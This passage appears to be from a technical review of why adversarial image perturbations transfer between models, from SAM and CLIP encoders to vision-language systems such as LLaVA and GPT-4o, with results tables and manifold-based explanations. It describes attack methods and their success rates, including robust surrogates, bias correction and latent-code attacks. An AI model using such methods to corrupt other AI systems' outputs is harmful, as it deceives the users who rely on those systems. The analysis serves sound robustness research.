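A value of 0 means no damage, and 100 means as much damage as the purpose-built attack. On the encoder used to compute the perturbation, the feature attack came close to 100. It rarely transferred to other encoders, and the transfers followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between encoders of different sizes that shared a training method, but even then it often failed. The easiest encoders to attack were DINO and MSN, which is trained to match the features of partly hidden pictures to those of complete ones.

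Attacks computed on a complete classifier or segmentation model transferred no more reliably, so the weak transfer is not specific to feature attacks. Pulfer and colleagues defined a targeted version of the feature attack but did not test it, so it is unclear whether it would have transferred better.

The two studies probably disagree partly because their perturbations differ in size. Pulfer and colleagues fixed the average change at about two and a half brightness levels, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows an average of up to 16, about six times as much. They also didn't use the random resizing that Inkawhich and colleagues used, and they report that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions probably also depends on the particular surrogate model.

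They also tested fine-tuned copies of three encoders. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when the attacker has only the original encoder. LoRA adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
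| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

The LoRA results resemble those of Xia and colleagues on adapted SAM models, whose encoders also had small added components. Full fine-tuning nearly stopped the attack. The fully fine-tuned models had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so learning classes did not make them vulnerable to an attack computed on an encoder that had not learned them.

### Limited transfer to vision-language models

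An attack on a vision-language model such as LLaVA has to disturb the victim's encoder, and the disturbance then has to change the language model's text.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, used CLIP ViT-L/14 to perturb 1,000 photographs with a budget of 8/255, then had several systems describe the results. They used a separate vision-language model to check whether each description could still fit the original photograph. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that failed this check. All three attacks are untargeted. Attack-Bard pushes the features away from their original values, VT-Attack also disrupts the relations between patches, and GDA is the paper's new method.

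| Victim | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA | 38.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| InternVL3 | 24.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.0 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 23.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 38.6 |

OpenFlamingo uses the surrogate as its encoder, so attacking it is a poor test of transfer. The last four victims use other encoders, and the older attacks spoiled at most a third of their descriptions. Some of those descriptions would have failed without an attack. The paper's table gives no rejection rate for clean pictures, but on InternVL3 it was presumably at most 13.4%, the rate under the weakest attack. Transfer also looks weak by a second measure, the similarity between picture and description computed with several CLIP models. Under VT-Attack, this similarity fell from 0.319 to 0.192 on OpenFlamingo, but only from 0.333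 to 0.322 on InternVL3.

Zhang and colleagues list the same encoder for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, yet VT-Attack succeeded less than half as often on LLaVA. The two systems may use different versions of the encoder or preprocess images differently. LLaVA's language model may also be less affected by damaged features.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer is limited because encoders rely on different parts of a picture, and because the parts an encoder emphasises are not the ones the language model uses for its answer. To test this, they took the 20% of patches most important to each model and measured the overlap as intersection over union. It was 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.112 between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14.

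Two random selections of 20% of the patches share 4% of all patches on average and together cover 36%, which gives an overlap of about 0.111. By this measure, the overlap between LLaVA and the encoder it is built on is no better than chance. But importance maps may be poor predictors of whether attacks transfer. Two models could attend to different patches of a dog and still respond to the same faint pattern, or respond to different patterns in the same patches.

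GDA concentrates the perturbation on the regions that match a caption of the picture. LLaVA's most important patches overlapped with these regions by 0.223, twice the chance level. On LLaVA, attacking the image features alone succeeded for 39.0% of pictures. Also pushing the picture away from its caption raised this to 44.2%, and disrupting the patches behind each noun raised it to 48.8%. Moving more of the perturbation budget to the matching regions raised it to 55.4%. This last step keeps the average limit at 8/255 but lets individual pixels exceed it, so the comparison with older attacks is not quite equal.

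The choice of surrogate mattered more than any of these refinements. VT-Attack succeeded against LLaVA on 46.0% of pictures with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, 28.4% with either CLIP ViT-B/16 or SigLIP, and 19.2% with DINOv2. GDA with DINOv2 reached 19.6%.

Reducing overfitting made untargeted attacks transfer much better. With a single surrogate, GDA succeeded for at most about 20% of pictures on GPT-4o, even at twice the usual budget. When Zhang and colleagues added standard techniques against overfitting, GDA reached 80.0% and VT-Attack 64.3%. Neither attack uses a target image, so untargeted attacks are not inherently limited to the weak transfer seen with one surrogate.

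### More robust surrogates

The best evidence that the surrogate is to blame comes from *VEAttack*, by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025). Their untargeted attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14. They also ran it on TeCoA and FARE, two versions of this encoder that other researchers had made more robust by adversarial training. The table gives CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human-written ones, for three systems with other encoders at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

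| Surrogate | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Standard CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Untargeted perturbations computed on standard CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only 5% to 6%. With FARE as the surrogate and the same objective, budget and number of steps, the scores fell by 33% and 27%. Springer and colleagues had found a similar benefit from robust surrogates in targeted attacks on classifiers.

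The sensitivity explanation predicts both results. Mei and colleagues make a similar argument, that a robust encoder resists faint, fine-grained noise, which forces the attack to make larger changes to the content of the features. The manifold explanation also fits the result if the patterns that a robust encoder ignores are mostly off-manifold, because the attack would then have to move along the manifold even without a target. Mei and colleagues did not measure the direction of the perturbations, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

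Perturbations computed on two other surrogates barely transferred to LLaVA. Those computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder cut mPLUG-Owl2's own score to 9.1 but lowered LLaVA's only from 115.5 to 114.5, and those computed on Qwen-VL's encoder did no better. Mei and colleagues note that the features of these encoders form separate clusters on a t-SNE map, and suggest that training on a particular system has made each encoder too specialised. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because a difference in feature coordinates alone would not stop a pixel perturbation from transferring.

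*VEAttack* is also relevant to whether the comparison on SAM was fair. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of distance made little difference to PATA, a targeted attack. It mattered much more for the untargeted attack on CLIP, which at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 7.1 with cosine similarity, but only to 39.6 with Euclidean distance. Mei and colleagues think that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate on a few entries of the feature vector that the language model may barely use.

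TAP, the untargeted attack in the SAM comparison, uses Minkowski distance instead of cosine similarity, so some of its weakness could come from the distance measure rather than the lack of a target. However, Croce and Hein destroyed most of SAM-H's masks using squared Euclidean distance, so the findings on CLIP may not apply to SAM.

### Measuring and removing surrogate-specific bias

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to isolate the part of a perturbation that comes from the surrogate rather than the photograph. They computed perturbations on a CLIP vision transformer from three starting images: the original photograph, random noise, and the average of all images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the original photograph and tested whether models could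 still match the photograph with its caption.

Perturbations from photographs, noise and the average image all worked on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, which combine pictures and text differently from CLIP, the perturbations from noise and the average image lost more of their effect than those from photographs. They kept more of it on a convolutional version of CLIP. A perturbation can therefore exploit properties shared by CLIP models without depending on what the picture shows.

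Yu and colleagues also compared the surrogate's gradients with those of each victim. On ALBEF and TCL, the gradients were more similar when the perturbation came from a photograph than when it came from noise or the average image. This gives some support to the manifold explanation's assumption that unrelated encoders respond more alike to natural images than to unnatural ones. But the explanation also requires the encoders to respond alike to particular directions around a natural image, and a single gradient similarity can't isolate these because it combines on-manifold and off-manifold directions. How closely the surrogate and victim are related also matters, since perturbations from unnatural images gave more similar gradients on the convolutional CLIP model than on ALBEF and TCL.

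Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses the average image with a little fresh noise as a reference. At each step it computes the ordinary gradient $g$ and a gradient $r$ from the reference perturbation, then removes most of what they have in common:

$$d = g-0.9\,\frac{\max(g\cdot r,\,0)}{\|r\|_2^2}\,r$$

For example, if $g=(3,4)$ and $r=(0,2)$, the corrected direction is $(3,\,0.4)$. The formula removes nine tenths of the component of $g$ along $r$ and keeps the perpendicular component. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, it leaves $g$ unchanged.

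With the CLIP transformer as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, DeBias-Attack made ALBEF rank a wrong caption first for 61.5% of the pictures it had previously matched correctly, compared with 51.8% for GLEAM, the best earlier attack. Against TCL, the rates were 65.0% and 50.3%. The correction helped less between TCL and ALBEF, which are related models. From ALBEF to TCL, DeBias-Attack's rate was 97.7% and GLEAM's was 96.3%, but from TCL to ALBEF, DeBias-Attack's was lower, at 93.4% compared with 98.2%.

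The sensitivity explanation predicts roughly this pattern, since removing the directions the surrogate is most sensitive to should help most against victim models that do not share that sensitivity and may hurt against those that do. However, these results compare whole attacks, and DeBias-Attack also replaces a word in the caption, so some of the gain may not come from the correction.

### Several targets instead of one

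Targeted attacks can overfit the surrogate as well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, argue that a single target image shows only one appearance of an object, and that an attack which imitates it too closely becomes tied to the surrogate's view of that image. They instead generate a set of pictures from a description of the target, keep those that the surrogate considers closest to the description, and pull the perturbed picture towards all of them. With target images $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, this part of the attack maximises

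$$\sum_k w_k\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(t_k)\big)=\frac{f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x+\delta)\|_2}\cdot\sum_k w_k\,\frac{f(t_k)}{\|f(t_k)\|_2}$$

The right-hand side follows from the definition of cosine similarity. It shows that pulling towards several targets is the same as pulling towards one weighted average of their features. There may be no possible picture whose features match this average, as with the average that Qin and colleagues used to attack SAM.

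SGHA-Attack also matches features in intermediate layers of the encoder, and averages over patches so that objects don't have to be in the same place. Wang and colleagues report better targeted transfer than with earlier methods, on both open and commercial models. If the averaging contributes to this, then what many pictures of an object have in common is a better target than the features of one real picture. The attack has no untargeted version, so it can't be used to estimate how much a target improves transfer.

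### Visible meaning and noise

If perturbations transfer because they carry natural content, the ones that transfer should have recognizable content, and the ones that fail should look like noise. None of these studies sorts perturbations by whether they transferred and then compares their appearance. Mei and colleagues come closest, but they compare targeted with untargeted attacks.

Two targeted attacks, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack, left recognisable outlines of fruit from the target image on a photograph of a green leaf. A third, M-Attack, left word-like shapes on a photograph of a sky. VEAttack's perturbations looked like unstructured noise. They were also much smaller, with an average Euclidean length of 4.4, compared with 15.3 for M-Attack, so their size may explain some of the difference in appearance.

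The noise did not stop VEAttack from changing the features of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder it had used. The similarity between clean and perturbed features fell to 0.44 under VEAttack and 0.55 under M-Attack, even though VEAttack's perturbation was smaller. Mei and colleagues found that VEAttack damages LLaVA's answers more than FOA-Attack does at 4/255. But VEAttack again had access to the model's own encoder, so this does not show that an untargeted attack transfers better.

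Inkawhich and colleagues also looked for meaning in the features of attacked images, using a program that finds text to match a picture's CLIP features. After their untargeted attack, the program described a train as "a bunch of luggage" and a salamander as "a painting of a cat". In most cases, though, the described subject stayed roughly the same and the texture changed. Hamburgers and pizzas became "fractals", and a salad became "glitchy". An untargeted attack can thus introduce features that CLIP associates with real things, but these are more often odd textures than new objects.

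Even visible content would not settle the question about the manifold, because a leaf with the faint outline of a fruit on it looks like a double exposure rather than a natural picture.

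## Measurements of how far perturbations leave the image manifold

Lu and colleagues concluded that transferable perturbations point along the image manifold, but they measured only how far features moved. Other researchers have estimated how much of a perturbation lies on the manifold, or have built attacks designed to stay on it. Almost all of this work uses image classifiers, and none of it measures TAP or AA, the attacks in the SAM comparison. The work can still help test the three possible meanings of "close to the manifold": that the perturbed picture looks natural, that its features lie among those of natural pictures, or that the perturbation itself points along the manifold.

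### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Researchers approximate the set of natural images because nobody has a formula for it. They often use an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a code of $k$ numbers and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. As the code varies, the decoded pictures trace out a $k$-dimensional surface that stands in for the manifold. Generative models also turn codes into pictures and can be used the same way.

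Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, use an autoencoder and treat the surface as flat near each picture, a step known as local linearisation:

1. Encode the picture $x$ as a code $c$, and decode $c$ to get a picture $x'$ that resembles $x$.
2. Raise one entry of $c$ slightly, decode again, and record how the picture changes. Repeat this for all $k$ entries.
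3. Make these $k$ changes the columns of a matrix $S$. Any combination of the columns counts as an on-manifold direction.
4. Find the combination closest to the perturbation $\delta$. This is the on-manifold part, and whatever remains is the off-manifold part:

$$\delta_{\text{on}} = S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}\delta,\qquad \delta_{\text{off}}=\delta-\delta_{\text{on}}$$

The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to that of $\delta$.

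A colour photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the size SAM uses, has 3,145,728 colour values. If the manifold has 40 dimensions, for example, a random direction has on average only 40/3,145,728 of its squared length along the manifold, or about one part in 79,000. If an attacker moves every colour value up or down at random by 8/255, the perturbation has a length of 55.6, but its component along the manifold has a length of only about 0.2. Brightening the whole photograph by 8/255 produces a change of the same length that lies almost entirely along the manifold, because a slightly brighter photograph is still a natural one.

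An attack could therefore have 100 times as large a share of its squared length on the manifold as a random perturbation and still have 99.9% of it off the manifold. The result depends heavily on the assumed dimension. Shamir and colleagues write that a typical autoencoder's code is 10 to 100 times smaller than the picture, which here means at least 31,000 dimensions. With 31,000 dimensions, a random direction would have 1% of its squared length on the manifold, nearly 800 times as much as with 40.

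### The dimpled-manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed the dimpled-manifold model to explain why classifiers have adversarial examples. In a three-dimensional illustration, the image manifold is a horizontal sheet with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The boundary stays close to the sheet instead of forming vertical walls between the classes. A tiny vertical step therefore takes a cat picture across the boundary, even though the nearest real picture of guacamole is far away along the sheet. If the model is right, ordinary adversarial perturbations should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

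Shamir and colleagues tested this with PGD attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. The table gives their results and the shares of squared length calculated from their length ratios.

| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values per picture | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| On-manifold share of squared length, random direction | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
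| On-manifold share of squared length, attack | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Share of the attack's effect due to its on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by an on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is a random direction. On MNIST and ImageNet, a larger share of the perturbation lay along the manifold than expected by chance, and only on CIFAR-10 was the share smaller. These figures don't show that classifiers are especially sensitive to off-manifold changes.

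The small effect of the on-manifold part and the long distances needed by on-manifold attacks add little evidence, because they mostly repeat the measurement of the on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length. If a classifier responds linearly to small changes, the on-manifold part of a perturbation along the gradient contributes the same share of the effect as of the squared length. An on-manifold attack must then go farther than an unrestricted one by a factor of one divided by the square root of that share. This gives 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 for the three datasets, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. On ImageNet, a network whose sensitivities were unrelated to the manifold would need an on-manifold perturbation 6.5 times as long as an unrestricted one, more than the 5.7 they found.

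The autoencoder's approximation of the image manifold is also coarse. Shamir and colleagues trained their ImageNet autoencoder only on images of goldfish and white sharks. They report an average distance of 38.8 between the original images and their reconstructions, while an ordinary adversarial perturbation in their test has a length of about 0.15. Their reported mean squared error implies a reconstruction distance about a tenth as large, but even that is about 26 times the length of the perturbation. They therefore calculate the on-manifold directions at a point much further from the original image than the attack moves it, and the directions at the image itself may differ.

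Shamir and colleagues measure perturbations by Euclidean length, which makes their results harder to apply to attacks on SAM that limit the change to each pixel. These attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so an unimportant patch of background changes as much as the edge of an object. They point out that this turns the perturbation away from the gradient and makes it look more like random noise.

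They leave transfer as the main open problem and hope that the shape of the manifold, which all classifiers share, will help explain it. If every classifier's boundary lies close to the manifold, a short off-manifold step might fool all of them, contrary to what Lu and colleagues suggest for SAM. But a manifold of 3,584 dimensions in a space of 150,528 has 146,944 perpendicular dimensions, compared with just one for a sheet in three dimensions. Two networks' dimples can therefore lie along different dimensions, in which case the same step would fool only one network. The model is compatible with the step either transferring or failing to transfer.

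Shamir and colleagues also argue that adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. An off-manifold step then has to be longer, and the gradient has a larger on-manifold component. This could explain why both Springer and colleagues and Mei and colleagues got better transfer from robust surrogates. But deeper dimples also mean weaker sensitivities, so the sensitivity explanation predicts the same improvement.

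### Manifolds that are known exactly

With artificial data, the manifold can be defined exactly instead of approximated. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. The manifold is the set of images this process can produce. To measure a perturbed image's distance from it, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation that produced the closest image.

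The closest picture was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold about equalled the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold at almost a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each picture by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

A random perturbation would give nearly the same result. The transformations have six parameters and the pictures have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would move a picture away from the manifold by 99.6% of the perturbation's length, or 97% with 50 neighbours. The experiments show that ordinary perturbations lie mostly off the manifold, but not that networks are more sensitive to those directions.

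Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors on a manifold defined by a formula. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

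They also proved that rare errors must be close to almost every point. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 0.10. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

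The bound holds regardless of where a network's errors are, so two equally accurate networks could both have errors close to almost every point without sharing any. A perturbation can therefore stay exactly on the manifold and still fail to transfer.

Spheres are a poor model of photographs in how much of a random small step stays on the manifold. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so 99.8% of the step is on-manifold, whereas nearly all of a random small step from a photograph is off-manifold. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors. If natural images vary along only a few dozen dimensions, errors on their manifold might be much harder to find than the 500-dimensional result suggests.

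### Attacks that stay on an approximate manifold

Stutz and colleagues also built on-manifold adversarial examples for pictures whose manifold is unknown. For each class, they trained a generative model with an encoder and a decoder. Their attack changes a picture's code instead of its pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}\;\ell\big(F(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

Here $z$ is the code of the original picture, $\zeta$ is the change to it, $F$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its loss for the correct label $y$. Because the decoder has learned only one class, the altered picture should still belong to that class. The resulting changes make sense to a person, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On photographs of faces, most of the results did not look realistic because the decoder was too poor.

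These attacks succeeded less often as the number of training pictures grew, while that number barely affected ordinary attacks on normally trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. This could make them transfer, since networks trained on the same pictures may misclassify the same new ones.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They also changed the latent codes of generative models. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

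| Data | Training | Ordinary PGD | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88 | 7.23 |

On normally trained classifiers, the on-manifold attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10. Its large advantage on adversarially trained classifiers is partly due to the perturbation limits. Adversarial training protects a network against small pixel changes, but the on-manifold attack limits only the change in the latent code, so the image itself may change a lot.

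A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues compares perturbations of equal length. For each CIFAR-10 class, they computed the principal components of the training pictures, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They then restricted an attack to either the 500 directions with the most variation or the 500 with the least. A normally trained classifier kept 12% accuracy when the attack used the high-variation directions and 22% when it used the low-variation ones. With all 3,072 directions available, the attack reduced accuracy to 5.27%.

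This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, who found that on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 had to move pictures about six times as far as off-manifold attacks. The results differ largely because the studies compare different numbers of dimensions. Shamir and colleagues give the on-manifold attack 128 dimensions and the off-manifold attack 2,944, whereas Xiao and colleagues give each attack 500. If a classifier's gradient pointed in a random direction, the off-manifold attack would be far stronger in the first comparison, and neither attack would have an advantage in the second. The classifiers in both studies may be about equally sensitive, per dimension, to on-manifold and off-manifold changes.

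Principal components also give a loose definition of "on-manifold", because they span a flat space that includes double exposures. AA could move a picture in a straight line towards its target, and the picture would still count as on the manifold.

### Leaving the distribution and still transferring

*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from an idea almost opposite to that of Lu and colleagues. It argues that classifiers handle pictures like their training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. An untargeted attack should therefore transfer better if it pushes a picture out of the distribution of its own class, and a targeted attack should transfer better if it pulls the picture into that of the target class.

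Their Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) changes the surrogate instead of the attack. It fine-tunes the surrogate so that the gradient an attacker would follow matches the direction in which pictures of class $y$ become more common. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the surrogate's probability for the class and $p_D(x\mid y)$ is the true distribution of its pictures, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_x\log p_D(x\mid y)\big\|_2^2$$

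Nobody knows $p_D$, but integration by parts turns this, up to a constant, into an expression without it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|_2^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet for 20 rounds, then run ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255. The table compares the fine-tuned surrogate with the original. It gives the percentage of images for which the untargeted attack made the victim model err, or the targeted attack made it output the target class.

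| Victim | Untargeted, original | Untargeted, fine-tuned | Targeted, original | Targeted, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.0 | 98.3 | 1.4 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.6 | 99.6 | 2.7 | 94.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.9 | 95.6 | 0.6 | 75.9 |
| ViT | 3.8 | 58.5 | – | – |

The untargeted DRA attack transfers extremely well without a natural target, even though it moves images away from their own distribution. Zhu and colleagues checked this shift with an out-of-distribution detector, which flagged images perturbed with DRA more clearly than those perturbed with ordinary PGD. Because the detector works from a classifier's outputs, the result suggests that images perturbed by untargeted attacks on classifiers don't have to look natural to a model for the attack to transfer.

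The detector does not measure whether the perturbations point along the manifold, but the objective gives some indication. Suppose pictures vary along each axis $i$ according to a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A typical picture is about $\sigma_i$ from the average along that axis, where the gradient of the log density has size about $1/\sigma_i$. If the standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, the gradient is about 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. A surrogate that matched the true distribution perfectly would therefore push pictures mostly along the axes where they vary least, and so off the manifold.

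The fine-tuned surrogate is only an approximation, and its perturbations look less like noise than ordinary PGD perturbations do. With corn as the target class, they added visible corn-like texture to a picture of a tree frog. Zhu and colleagues didn't split the perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, so we don't know which part made them transfer.

They report that perturbations computed for the same image on different surrogates were almost uncorrelated under ordinary PGD and much more similar under DRA. They attribute this to the data distribution, which is the same for every model. The sensitivity explanation also accounts for it, because the first term of the fine-tuning objective penalises large gradients and so should weaken the surrogate's most extreme sensitivities.

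### Predicting transfer from shared features

If attacks transfer because models represent natural images similarly, they should transfer better between models whose features are more alike. Dale, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024), using pairs drawn from five convolutional networks and three sets of images. They reduced the surrogate's features to a low-dimensional map, placed the victim's features for the same images on it, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. They then attacked the victim with a single gradient step computed on the surrogate, limiting the perturbation to about 8/255.

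The distance between the sets had a correlation of −0.56 with the victim's accuracy under attack, so victims with less similar features tended to be less accurate under attack. Dale and colleagues define low accuracy as a successful attack, which implies that attacks transferred better between models with less similar features. They conclude the opposite because they treat high accuracy as success when they interpret the correlation. Differences in accuracy before the attack could also affect the result, since one of the networks started out much less accurate than the others.

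Dale and colleagues also pad the shorter feature vectors with zeros so that all have 2,048 entries, which assumes that the same entry means the same thing in both networks. Two networks could therefore be far apart on the map just because their feature coordinates differ. The method also maps only the features of unperturbed pictures, so it provides no evidence for closeness to the manifold in any of the three senses.

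### A discriminator as a guide to the manifold

*OMG-ATTACK* (Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano, 2023) combines an untargeted feature attack with a penalty for looking unnatural. A generator network learns to perturb each picture so that its features in the surrogate move away from their original values. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish patches of perturbed pictures from patches of real ones. The generator is penalized when the discriminator succeeds, so the pictures that the discriminator classifies as real serve as the manifold here.

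The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack changed the model's answer. The attacked model is a ResNet-50 for traffic signs and birds, and a ResNet-18 for digits. AdvGAN is an older attack that also uses a generator and a discriminator.

| Data | OMG-Attack: surrogate | OMG-Attack: victim | PGD: surrogate | PGD: victim | AdvGAN: surrogate | AdvGAN: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
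| Digits (MNIST) | 99.4 | 89.7 | 99.9 | 70.9 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Traffic signs | 67.5 | 58.9 | 33.5 | 10.7 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Birds | 47.0 | 48.3 | 94.3 | 31.1 | 75.1 | 17.6 |

OMG-Attack keeps nearly all of its effect on traffic signs and birds, although the best pixel-based attack still changed more answers on birds (54.2%). This benefit evidently does not require a natural target. The result fits the idea that perturbations transfer when the pictures remain natural, but AdvGAN transferred poorly despite its discriminator, so the discriminator alone cannot explain the transfer. Bar Tal and colleagues limited the average change to a picture, whereas the other attacks limited the change to each pixel. Some of the digits altered by OMG-Attack look different to a person.

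Training with a per-pixel limit failed because the discriminator could always recognise the perturbed pictures. Whether a picture "looks natural" therefore depends on who or what is judging it, since a person may see nothing wrong with a picture perturbed within such a limit, while a network trained to find the perturbation detects it easily.

### Perturbations made in a generative model's code

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forcing a perturbation along the manifold and then testing transfer on a wide range of models. Its attack (LTA) encodes a photograph with the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, changes the code to raise a surrogate classifier's loss, and decodes the result with the generator's decoder. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the code has 4,096 numbers, about 2% as many as the picture has colour values, so the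 decoder can't produce most pixel patterns. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255 but doesn't rule them out.

The table gives the error rates, in per cent, caused by perturbations computed on ResNet-50. P2FA and BFA are feature attacks that change pixels directly. DiffAttack, like LTA, relies on a generative model.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 98.8 | 98.2 | 39.4 | 82.5 |
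| BFA | 94.1 | 93.7 | 49.5 | 83.4 |
| DiffAttack | 51.0 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| LTA | 96.3 | 92.8 | 71.3 | 91.4 |

P2FA did slightly better on the two convolutional networks, which resemble the surrogate, but LTA was much stronger on the transformers, ViT and Swin-T. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA caused 93.7% error on ViT, compared with 38.8% for the next-best attack. The manifold explanation predicts this pattern if related networks respond similarly both on and off the manifold, while less closely related ones agree mainly along it.

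Of the attacks on unseen models described here, LTA most strongly supports the claim that perturbations transfer when they point along the manifold. LTA has no target image, so if the claim is correct, using a target is only one way to get such a perturbation, and perhaps not a very good one.

The decoder's surface differs from the set of natural images. An attacker can choose codes that decode to unnatural pictures, and even an unchanged code decodes to a photograph slightly different from the original. DiffAttack shows that using a generative model does not guarantee good transfer. LTA also averages its gradient over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the picture at each step, and it smooths the change to the code every ten steps. Similar techniques make ordinary pixel attacks transfer better.

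Shaar and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to smoothness. Their decoder turns small changes in the code into broad, gradual changes in the picture, and they argue that different architectures respond more similarly to these than to fine texture. Sharma and colleagues had already improved transfer by blurring the gradient, without any model of natural images. A smooth change can still be unnatural, such as a faint blotch of colour that no light source in the scene could produce. To test whether the manifold contributes anything beyond smoothness, one could compare LTA with a pixel attack that has the same resizing and budget but is restricted to equally smooth, unnatural patterns.
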